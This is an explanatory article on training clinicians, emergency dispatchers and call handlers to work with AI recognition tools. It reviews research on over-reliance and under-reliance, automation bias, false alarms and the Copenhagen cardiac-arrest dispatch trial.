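# Training clinicians and call-centre staff to work with AI recognition tools

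## Recognition tools and the people who use them

A recognition tool is software that detects a possible sign of a condition in speech, images or records and alerts a person to it. Hospitals use these tools to mark possible fractures on X-rays and possible polyps on colonoscopy video, and to search patient records for people who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Emergency call centres can use them to detect a possible cardiac arrest during a live call, and some companies use them to detect distress in customer calls. The operator is the clinician, dispatcher or call handler who works with the tool and makes the decision.

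Law and professional custom both keep a human operator involved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers and users of high-risk systems to build in human oversight, so that people can monitor the system and intervene. For emergency calls, Intrado (2026), a supplier of 911 technology, states that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources or close an incident without explicit human authorisation. Such a rule protects patients only if the operator can tell a correct flag from a false one and notice what the tool has missed, and the software does not teach either skill.

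### From input to action

Suppose a woman calls because her husband has collapsed, and she tells the dispatcher that he is breathing but that it sounds like snoring. Gasps during a cardiac arrest can pass for breathing, which is one reason dispatchers miss the condition. Software turns her speech into text, compares the call with patterns from earlier calls, and gives it a score that rises with the strength of the match. The software flags the call if the score reaches 0.8. The score stays at 0.6 for half a minute, then rises to 0.85 when she mentions the colour of his lips, and a flag appears on the dispatcher's screen. If the display shows only flags, the dispatcher never learns that the score had already been fairly high for half a minute. Some products are simpler. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes systems that transcribe a call and pinpoint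 urgent keywords.

In a randomised trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers had to decide how to respond when a recognition tool flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest. A dispatcher could accept the flag and start coaching the caller through chest compressions, check it by asking the caller to watch the patient's chest and call out each breath, or ignore it and carry on with the standard questions. A correct flag helps the patient only if someone acts on it.

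The same chain applies on a hospital ward, where the tool analyses pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results instead of speech. In one sepsis programme that Strong and colleagues include, the evaluators measured how often an alert led to an action, whether staff completed the screening and started the treatment protocol, and the death rate adjusted for how ill the patients were. In some settings, staff can also order a decisive test after the flag, which a dispatcher cannot do. In a trial of screening for weak heart function in obstetric patients, software analysed signals from a digital stethoscope and an electrocardiogram, and the investigators counted a positive result only after an ultrasound scan of the heart had confirmed it.

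Tools also differ in where they enter the work. Strong and colleagues group the arrangements into three broad modes. A second-reader tool marks a case that the clinician also examines. A triage tool reorders the queue, so an urgent scan that it fails to flag can wait longer. In a propose-and-verify arrangement, the software drafts an output that the clinician corrects and signs off.

A few tools go further and shape what the operator perceives. In a study of newborn babies' brain recordings, software compressed about an hour of signal into about five seconds of sound, giving more weight to the parts its attention mechanism picked out. People listening to the sound could tell whether seizures were present about as accurately as experienced neurophysiologists could from the full recording. This saves a lot of time, but a listener who wants to catch the software's mistakes has to go back to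 the full recording.

### The four outcomes

A case either has the condition or does not, and the tool either flags it or stays silent.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Correct flag | False alarm |
| Silence | Miss | Correct silence |

Five terms describe how often each outcome occurs, and why:

- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the tool flags.
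- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the tool leaves unflagged.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct.
- The threshold is the score above which the tool gives a flag.

Vendors tend to quote sensitivity and specificity, which are calculated from cases whose true state is already known. An operator sees a flag without knowing whether it is correct, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the proportion of flags that are correct. This depends on the base rate as well as on the tool, so when a condition is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the tool is accurate.

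Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The vendor or the employer usually chooses the threshold, and the operator has to work with the results. Some of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed reported that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' review burden and disrupted their work.

The table depends on someone eventually being able to establish whether the condition was present. That is a reasonable assumption for a hip fracture but often not for distress in a voice, which makes flags about emotion harder to teach and to score.

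### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong. A commission error is acting on wrong output, such as when an endoscopist removes harmless tissue because the software drew a box around it. An omission error is failing to notice something because the tool did not flag it, such as when the endoscopist withdraws the scope past a flat polyp because no box appeared.

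These two mistakes call for different habits. A flag interrupts the work, so the endoscopist at least knows that there is something to judge. For most of the procedure there is no flag, and nothing on the screen shows when a closer look would have helped. A course that drills people in responding to flags may therefore do little to reduce the errors they make when there is no flag.

Some polyps are so faint that the endoscopist would have missed them even without the tool, so a miss by the tool does not always lead to an omission error by the operator. To attribute a missed polyp to the tool's failure to flag it, an assessor needs some idea of the endoscopist's unaided skill, meaning the ability to do the task without the tool.

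Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right, as when a ward nurse dismisses a correct sepsis flag. A doctor is also under-relying if the tool correctly raises no flag and they order more tests with no other reason for concern, though the harm is usually smaller. One person can show both faults in a single shift, dismissing flags but feeling reassured when there are none, so "How much do you trust the tool?" is a poor question. It is still a common one. Of the 57 studies in which Strong and colleagues found an explicit measure of trust, 41 relied mainly on participants' self-reports.

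Two further terms describe the tendencies behind over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves, and it leads to both commission and omission errors. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. People often overlook that this definition depends on the error rate. Light checking may be a sensible use of time if a tool hardly ever fails, so nobody can call an operator complacent without knowing how often the tool goes wrong.

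### Six working situations

How much an operator can do about a doubtful flag depends on the job. The table shows what is typical, but local practice varies a good deal.

| Operator | Time to decide | Other evidence at hand | Clinical knowledge | Does the truth come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Minutes, with the option to look again | Earlier scans, the referral, colleagues | Specialist | Sometimes, from surgery, biopsy or later scans |
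| Endoscopist | Seconds while the tissue is in view | A closer look, a tissue sample | Specialist | Usually for tissue sent to the laboratory, rarely for what nobody saw |
| Ward clinician | Minutes to hours | The patient, the notes, new tests | Professional, not always specialist | Partly, because treatment changes the outcome |
| Emergency dispatcher | Seconds to a few minutes | The caller's answers and background sound | From scripted protocols to nursing or paramedic training | Seldom, unless the ambulance service sends it back |
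| Crisis-line worker | Minutes, sometimes an hour | The caller's words and tone, direct questions | Training in crisis support, often no clinical qualification | Rarely, since many callers are anonymous |
| Commercial call handler | Minutes, often under a time target | Account history, the caller's answers | Usually none | Almost never |

Radiologists and call takers differ most visibly in how much time they have. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can enlarge the image, open last year's scan and ask a nearby colleague. A call taker has to read a recognition tool's flag while also listening, typing, assessing, prioritising and coordinating, all of which AT&T (2026) describes as happening at once. NTIA adds that many call takers do this work across fragmented computer systems.

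Delay may also lead to deaths. HealthDay's *When Every Minute Counts, More 911 Callers Are Waiting For Help* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* analysis of American emergency calls. Among suspected cardiac arrests in 2025, about 14% of patients died at the scene when an ambulance arrived within five minutes, 52% when it took up to ten, and nearly 67% when it took up to twenty. The analysis does not tie any single death to a slow ambulance, and places with slow ambulances differ from others in many ways. Still, a dispatcher who takes forty seconds to weigh a flag before sending help delays the ambulance by that long. "Always verify before acting" could therefore be bad advice for dispatchers, even though it is decent advice for radiologists.

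Clinical knowledge matters because it lets the operator judge a flag independently. A ward doctor can think of several reasons why a patient's pulse might be high after surgery. A bank's call handler who sees a distress flag has only a general sense of how upset people sound and whatever the employer has taught. Unlike a radiologist reading an image, the handler can ask the customer, but an embarrassed customer may well deny that anything is wrong.

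The last column probably matters most for training, because people learn how a tool behaves by finding out when it was wrong. An endoscopist who sends a flagged polyp to the laboratory gets the result within days. A ward clinician whose flagged patient recovers after antibiotics cannot tell from the recovery alone whether the treatment worked or the flag was a false alarm. A crisis-line worker may never hear of the caller again. Operators who get so little feedback can work with a tool for years and become confident about it without learning much about it. Trainers can partly make up for this with seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that they deliberately place in training or test cases where they know the truth.

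### How common the tools are

Headlines from December 2026 may make AI recognition seem more common in American 911 centres than it is. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only considering a system, and it covers AI in general, not just recognition tools. The respondents thought that AI should start with call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. A transcript can be wrong and a call taker can over-rely on it, but transcription alone does not flag a medical condition. So 42% is at best an upper limit on the share of centres using a recognition tool, and the true share is probably far lower.

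SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appeared a day later and covers research by APCO International, a professional body for emergency communications, and the technology company RapidSOS. It lists the same three priorities, and the two articles appear to describe the same survey. If they do, replacing "piloting or evaluating" with "exploring" changed the headline figure by about 25 percentage points.

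An older survey shows more clearly what the AI does. It was a joint project between NENA, an association of 911 professionals, and the software vendor Carbyne, announced in NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). Police1 puts the number of responses at 1,379. Among those already using AI, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, one in four used real-time transcription and 19% used translation. Only 10% of these adopters were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants, the category closest to recognition. Confusingly, this survey also has a 42% figure, for centres that did not use AI but were interested in it.

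Other counts from 2026 vary with the question and the people asked. Intrado found that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI of some kind. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) found that 23% of 1,975 staff used it in daily work, but its sample also included police, prison, fire and ambulance staff. Companies that sell to these agencies produced or co-produced all of these surveys, except possibly Carey's, which is a reason for some caution about the enthusiasm they report. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) says AI is arriving "gradually" in emergency centres, which fits these figures better than the headlines do.

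Adoption has been slow overall, but Seattle's fire department had been using AI to analyse medical calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

The review by Strong and colleagues shows how much research has been done on these tools in hospitals, not how widely hospitals use them. Of its 140 studies, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 20 screening and triage. Benefits of some kind were reported in 121 studies, but many studies took place in controlled settings and few tracked the effects on patients. Much of the evidence about working with these tools therefore comes from specialists interpreting images, who tend to have more time and clinical knowledge than call handlers.

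Training has not kept up even with current use. In the PowerDMS survey, 66% of agencies had given their employees no formal AI training, and half had no AI policy. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, argue that every investment in AI-assisted call handling assumes a capable person at the console, and that an undertrained one may feed bad data into systems that the whole agency is starting to depend on. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* describes a working group, announced in October 2025, that is writing best practices for emergency centres, including for training.

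## How over-reliance develops and how it shows

Over-reliance usually begins with a tool that works well. For example, a radiologist's hospital might install software that marks possible fractures. In the first week, she studies each X-ray in full before looking at the marks, and the marks keep matching her findings. Her checking takes time and never changes a report, so she starts looking at the marks first and only glancing at the rest of the image. A month later, the software leaves a faint wrist fracture unmarked, and she reports the X-ray as normal. Unless the patient comes back, she never learns of the mistake, so she keeps trusting the software.

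Each step is a reasonable response to what she has seen so far, so the drift is hard for her to notice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe two feedback loops that cause it. Correct output raises trust and makes checking seem less worthwhile, and if checking less has no bad result, the habit strengthens. A failure lowers trust and makes checking seem more worthwhile.

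They tested the idea on 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Whenever something broke, an automated aid identified the cause, and the student could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs before confirming it. The students also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. They had already learned to find the faults without the aid, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to always cross-check its diagnoses.

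The aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half of the students. The other half saw only correct diagnoses until the end, when the aid gave everyone a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed this wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

However, students who got twenty correct diagnoses in a row from the aid before its final failure did not make more errors than those who got five. Checking also did not decline measurably over two hours in the groups that worked longest. Students who had not seen the aid fail early on opened 92.0% of the readings they needed, compared with 97.4% for those who had, and the gap stayed about the same throughout. Within a single session, then, whether a person had ever seen the aid fail mattered more than how long it had been working. Checking may well decline over months on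 a ward, which a two-hour experiment cannot test.

The students' trust in the tool changed more than their behaviour did. One early failure lowered their trust ratings so much that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to restore them. Those students kept checking carefully even after their trust had recovered, which is another reason not to judge reliance by asking people how much they trust the tool.

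### What attention has to do with it

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. They treated complacency as a lapse in monitoring and automation bias as a flaw in decision-making. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

They argue that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The automated task gets less attention because it seems to be going fine. Automation bias also depends on attention, because nobody can weigh the evidence against a flag without first taking in that evidence.

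The 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis show how this happens. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Reichenbach and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason. Eleven people is a very small sample, but it suggests that weighing the evidence badly may be less common than failing to check it or take it in. Telling operators to think critically does little to help those who never opened the evidence, such as a patient's scan from the previous year.

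Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not cure complacency. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though the results from the students who met an early failure give some reason to doubt that.

If the account is right, call takers are more at risk of over-reliance than radiologists because they do so many things at once. This prediction is plausible, but it comes from laboratory work on other tasks.

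### The first failure

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when a reliable aid first fails. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. Some had an aid that worked perfectly over several trials, and while it worked they were faster, more accurate and under less strain. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group no diagnosis. A control group had no aid throughout.

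Wrong advice and a sudden loss of advice both made participants slower and less accurate and added to their workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, but participants took longer when the advice was missing.

In a later talk for NASA, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, Wickens (2021) compared automation to trees, since taller ones do more damage when they fall. By this analogy, when a recognition tool has a better record, each of its rare failures may be harder to catch. The better tool doesn't necessarily cause more harm overall, because it also fails less often.

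For recognition tools, it is probably wrong to conclude from the experiment that misses matter less than false alarms. Someone whose aid has given advice on every earlier fault can notice when it gives none. But a recognition tool gives no alert on most cases, so a miss looks the same to the user as a case with nothing to find.

An eye-tracking experiment shows that breast-screening readers can miss more cancers when AI software fails to flag them than when they work without it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the software missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked without it and 39% when they worked with it. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report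 on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that their eyes settled on fewer points in these cases and stayed there for less time. The sample was small and the experimenters deliberately included many AI errors, but the experiment did compare the same readers with and without the tool.

### How strongly a wrong suggestion pulls

In Sánchez's view, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest experimental figures on wrong suggestions. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard score for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested category from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

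| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a supervisor who looked only at those cases could not have told them apart. The inexperienced readers were the most easily led to choose a more serious category than the image warranted.

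These figures do not give an error rate for ordinary practice. The researchers wrote the suggestions for a product that did not exist, and they chose to make 30% of those in the main set wrong. Sánchez considers that far higher than the error rate of a tool in clinical use. If readers followed a tool in half of the cases where it erred, a tool that erred in 2% of cases would mislead them in 1% of all cases, while one that erred in 30% would mislead them in 15%.

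Even that correction is too simple, because the share of errors people follow would not stay at half. Readers may grow wary if they meet an error in every third or fourth case, but may stop looking for errors if they haven't met one for months. People might therefore follow a good tool's rare errors more often than they followed the invented product's frequent ones. Errors that researchers make up may also be easier or harder to catch than an algorithm's own, and no patient depended on the answers.

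According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with how radiologists perform without the product. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to categorise anyway, in which case the wrong suggestions do not account for the whole drop.

People can also over-rely on human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent. This suggests that over-reliance is partly an ordinary response to advice when people are unsure.

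### Right findings, wrong actions

Someone who recognises a sign correctly can still make the wrong decision about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, without images. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was right for some cases and deliberately wrong for others. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or routine annual screening.

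Residents chose the correct plan in 84.0% of evaluations when the estimate was right and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Even when they picked the right category despite a wrong estimate, their plan followed the estimate in 19.4% of evaluations, or roughly 18 of 93. No resident saw the same case twice, so the experiment cannot show that any of them abandoned a better plan. The results do suggest that a test asking trainees only to name what they see would miss some over-reliance.

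The residents' confidence in the AI fell when its estimate was wrong. The junior residents' median rating dropped from 4 out of 5 to 3, so many of them seem to have sensed a problem but followed the estimate anyway.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions did not fall when software gave them an incorrect suggestion. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each read four real children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the records, software underlined the passages that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. Participants were right in 62.5% of decisions when the suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was incorrect. On a scale where 1 meant confident and 2 very confident, they averaged 1.31 with correct suggestions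 and 1.40 with incorrect ones.

The 40.0% comes from 10 decisions about two children, so a couple of different answers would have changed it a lot. Accuracy without the software was 66.7%, higher than with correct suggestions, which shows how noisy the numbers are. One of the two records mistakenly included a sentence stating that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six participants who saw that suggestion got the case wrong. Three of the six who read the record without the software also got it wrong, so it is hard to attribute many of these errors to the suggestion.

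### Does experience protect?

In most of these experiments, the novices did worse. In the breast-imaging study, the ten junior residents chose the correct plan in 77.3% of evaluations when the risk estimate was right, but in 45.3% when it was wrong. For the ten advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, the rate fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the autism study, when the suggestion was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while fully trained clinicians got two of six wrong.

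*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with nine readers, found the same pattern when software falsely flagged aneurysms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw its false flags. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

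Experts and non-experts were misled by AI at similar rates, however, in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists judge 96 videos with and without AI. When an endoscopist was right at first and the software then gave a wrong answer, non-experts switched to the wrong answer in 15 of 52 decisions (29%) and experts in 5 of 18 (28%).

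Part of the disagreement comes from how each team defined experience. The junior residents lacked skills that the advanced ones had. Even when the AI estimate was right, the juniors put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right category. But the Barrett's non-experts had practised for an average of ten years, compared with fifteen for the experts, and saw nearly as many Barrett's cases a year. The Barrett's study also had only four experts, too few to rule out a real difference between the groups.

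The task also matters, because a written description gives the reader the findings, while a reader of mammograms or endoscopy videos has to find the evidence first. The wrong risk estimates also differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who knew the subject had a good chance of noticing that an estimate conflicted with the description. The scoring may have widened the contrast, because Dusunceli Atman and colleagues accepted any category within the correct broad group.

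A deeper reason is probably that these experiments mostly test whether people can reject a wrong suggestion while concentrating on one case, and knowledge of the subject clearly helps with that. It is less obvious that knowledge helps someone who has stopped checking the suggestions. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts when other tasks competed for their attention, so a senior dispatcher on a busy night may be no better protected than a new one.

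Professional experience is also different from experience with the tool. In the life-support simulation, students who had seen the aid make twenty correct diagnoses were not significantly better at catching the wrong one than students who had seen five. Having already seen the aid fail once made a much bigger difference to whether they caught the error.

This makes novices the most urgent group to train, along with call handlers who have no clinical background and so little basis for doubting a flag. Senior staff need training too, because even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Experience may also lead people to reject correct suggestions, since the fully trained clinicians in the autism study were right in only 56% of decisions when the software's suggestion was correct.

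### Signs a supervisor can observe

Shorter checks are the easiest sign of over-reliance to log, but also the easiest to misread. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), shows that the radiologists in the mammography experiment spent less time on each image as the session went on. They may have become complacent, but people also get faster at most tasks with practice. In the life-support simulation, the students who had met an early failure opened more of the relevant readings than the others, but their checking time did not differ significantly.

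The information an operator opens or asks for is therefore better evidence of over-reliance than the time spent. A supervisor can check whether a radiologist still calls up earlier scans, or whether a dispatcher still asks properly about breathing when no flag has appeared. Asking operators after a case what the evidence showed also helps. Four of the 77 students who rejected the final wrong diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked, compared with four of the five who had checked everything and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

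Operators who rely on the tool too much also tend to report fewer findings outside the areas it flags. Few departments can track their readers' eye movements, but a department can count how often a radiologist reports something the software left unmarked, or how often an endoscopist removes a polyp that had no box around it. A falling count may have another cause, such as a software update that catches more or a run of easier cases. Having a colleague examine a sample of the same cases without the tool would help to show whether over-reliance is the cause.

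High agreement with the tool is weak evidence of over-reliance by itself. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases, a perfect operator agrees with it 95 times, and an operator who copies it agrees all 100 times, including the five where it is wrong. To tell the two apart, a supervisor has to identify the cases the tool got wrong, using biopsies, later scans or seeded errors, and check whether agreement drops on them. If it stays high, the operator is over-relying on the tool, even if the overall figures are good.

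Confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. When Roser and colleagues took the AI away from endoscopists who had started with it, the endoscopists became less confident but no less accurate. When endoscopists using the AI switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, their confidence, if anything, rose, from 2.80 to 3.77 on a scale of 0 to 9. The rise was based on only 31 switches and was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as the rise among those who switched from wrong to right.

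A supervisor can look for the same gap by asking operators how sure they are as they make each decision, then comparing their answers with the outcomes. Call centres seldom learn the outcomes, so this comparison is mostly possible on practice calls with a known answer.

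## How under-reliance develops and how it shows

Under-reliance often starts with false alarms. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 82% of the cardiac arrest flags dispatchers saw in the Copenhagen trial were false. According to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues), the city's emergency medical centre had about 65 dispatchers, so each would have seen an average of roughly 40 flags over the trial's sixteen months, about 33 of them false. A dispatcher with that history has good reason to expect the next flag to be false, and may ignore one of the seven that are right.

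If Copenhagen's dispatchers did discount the flags, it is more likely because the flags were usually wrong, as they tend to be for any rare condition, than because of alert fatigue, the common term for operators responding less as alerts pile up. They had 40 flags in sixteen months, or two or three a month, which is hardly enough to tire anyone. Showing fewer flags would help a tired operator, but it would help a distrustful one only if it removed false alarms and kept the correct flags.

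A single error can also damage trust for a long time, as it did in the life-support simulation, and an error that looks foolish may do the most harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automation, cites research suggesting that people's dependence on a tool varies with how obvious its errors are. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely for a national network with a tool that flags bleeding inside the skull. Many complained of false alarms from harmless calcium deposits or streaks on the image. A radiologist who can tell calcium from blood at a glance may decide that a tool that can't is useless on hard cases too. That doesn't follow, because different things are difficult for software and for people.

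Some flags arrive after the operator has decided. Seven comments in the survey mentioned output that was late or missing when the radiologist dictated the report. Accepting a late flag means reopening finished work and admitting a possible mistake, so operators probably need stronger evidence to accept it than they would have needed before deciding.

Operators also get lopsided feedback. If a dispatcher acts on a false alarm, the ambulance crew finds the patient awake and the error is plain. If she ignores a correct alert, the crew finds a cardiac arrest, but she may never hear about it. According to Zicari and colleagues, each Copenhagen dispatcher handles only 10 to 20 arrests a year, so there are few chances to learn. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* notes that SOS Alarm, which handles Sweden's emergency calls, does not continuously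 review its cardiac arrest calls. The paper also describes a programme of education, simulation and feedback that raised dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest from 89% to 95%, though the feedback's contribution to that gain is unknown.

Fear of blame has a less certain effect. About a third of the teleradiologists (21 of 65) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, which should make them more likely to accept flags, including false ones. Others worried about flags that appeared after they had signed a report, and one wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me." Such worries give radiologists a reason to want the tool removed, but they are weak evidence that fear of blame makes people ignore correct flags.

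### What false alarms do to trust in silence

A false alarm gives an operator reason to doubt the tool's next flag, but much less reason to doubt the tool when it raises no flag. Researchers have argued for two decades about whether people treat these two cases differently.

The distinction comes from Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings. He used "compliance" for acting on a flag and "reliance" for not taking precautions when there is no flag. (His "reliance" is narrower than the "reliance" in "over-reliance", which covers both.) *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, explains why the two should be independent. The right response to a flag depends on the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value), which falls as false alarms increase, while the right response to silence depends on the share of silences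 that are correct, which falls as misses increase. A perfectly rational operator would therefore let false alarms change only her response to flags, and misses only her response to silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people do not behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching for faults on a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 faults but gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

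Misses did not slow the students' response to flags. When the miss-prone aid gave a flag, they reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to react to a correct flag, apparently because they checked the gauge first. These results fit Meyer's account, but the students with the false-alarm-prone aid also steered worse than the perfect-aid group while their aid was silent. This suggests that they kept looking at the gauge even though silence from their aid was always correct. They also detected faults less accurately than students who had no aid.

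Dixon and colleagues suggested that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they make a tool seem unreliable in general. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures. Before each picture, a red cue indicated that the digit was there and a green cue that it was not. The students learned after every answer whether they had been right, so a miss was as visible as a false alarm. False alarms still had the wider effect. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, students gave the green cues no measurable weight, although 90% of the green ones were correct. Making the green cues less reliable did not change how students responded to red ones. The researchers suggest this may be because people fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them wary when a tool indicates that no target is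 there.

The answer also depends on what researchers measure. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found the imbalance in people's decisions and response times but not in their stated confidence, and concluded that the two responses are "separate, but related". The responses now look unlikely to be fully independent, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledged that their own results could not rule out a single underlying trust that shows in both.

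These experiments were easier for the operator than most real work. Half of the trials contained a fault or a target, and even the false-alarm-prone aid's flags were correct 56% of the time, compared with 18% in Copenhagen. If the pattern does carry over, a dispatcher who has had many false alarms will keep checking for cardiac arrest when no flag appears. That would protect patients from the tool's misses, but the rest of the call would suffer somewhat.

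### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues had good reason to expect their tool to help. Across the 169,049 calls it processed, it detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The researchers randomly showed or hid the tool's flag on 5,242 flagged calls, and dispatchers who saw no flag could not tell whether one had been hidden. After excluding false alarms, repeat calls, calls from the police and calls where someone had already started resuscitation, the researchers had 654 calls left.

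| | Flag shown | Flag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Not recognised | 22 | 32 |
| Dispatcher started resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Time from flag to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers apparently did not comply with the flags. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), two of whom were also researchers on the trial, wrote more strongly in *To explain or not to explain?* that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on them.

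That is hard to reconcile with a group that recognised 93% of the flagged arrests, partly because the two pairs of percentages describe different calls. The figures of 85.0% and 77.5% cover all the arrests, including those the tool missed. The trial compared only arrests the tool had detected, and many of these were probably also clear to a trained listener. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them with no flag on the screen, so a flag could add at most 9.5 percentage points.

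The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which it could not have produced even if every dispatcher had obeyed every flag. A gain of 9 points would still have shown up clearly, but the trial could easily have missed a more realistic gain of 3 or 4. The shortfall in calls, with 654 analysed instead of the planned 712, mattered little by comparison. The counts are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7.

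Although the room for improvement was limited, there is some evidence that dispatchers passed over correct flags. At the rate in the hidden-flag group, they would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests without any help. They missed 22, so the flag may have helped dispatchers recognise about 8 of the 30 arrests where it could have made a difference. This evidence rests on very few calls.

The timing is better evidence of under-reliance, because here the tool had room to help. Dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the flag appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. If they had trusted the flags, the delay should have shrunk to a few seconds.

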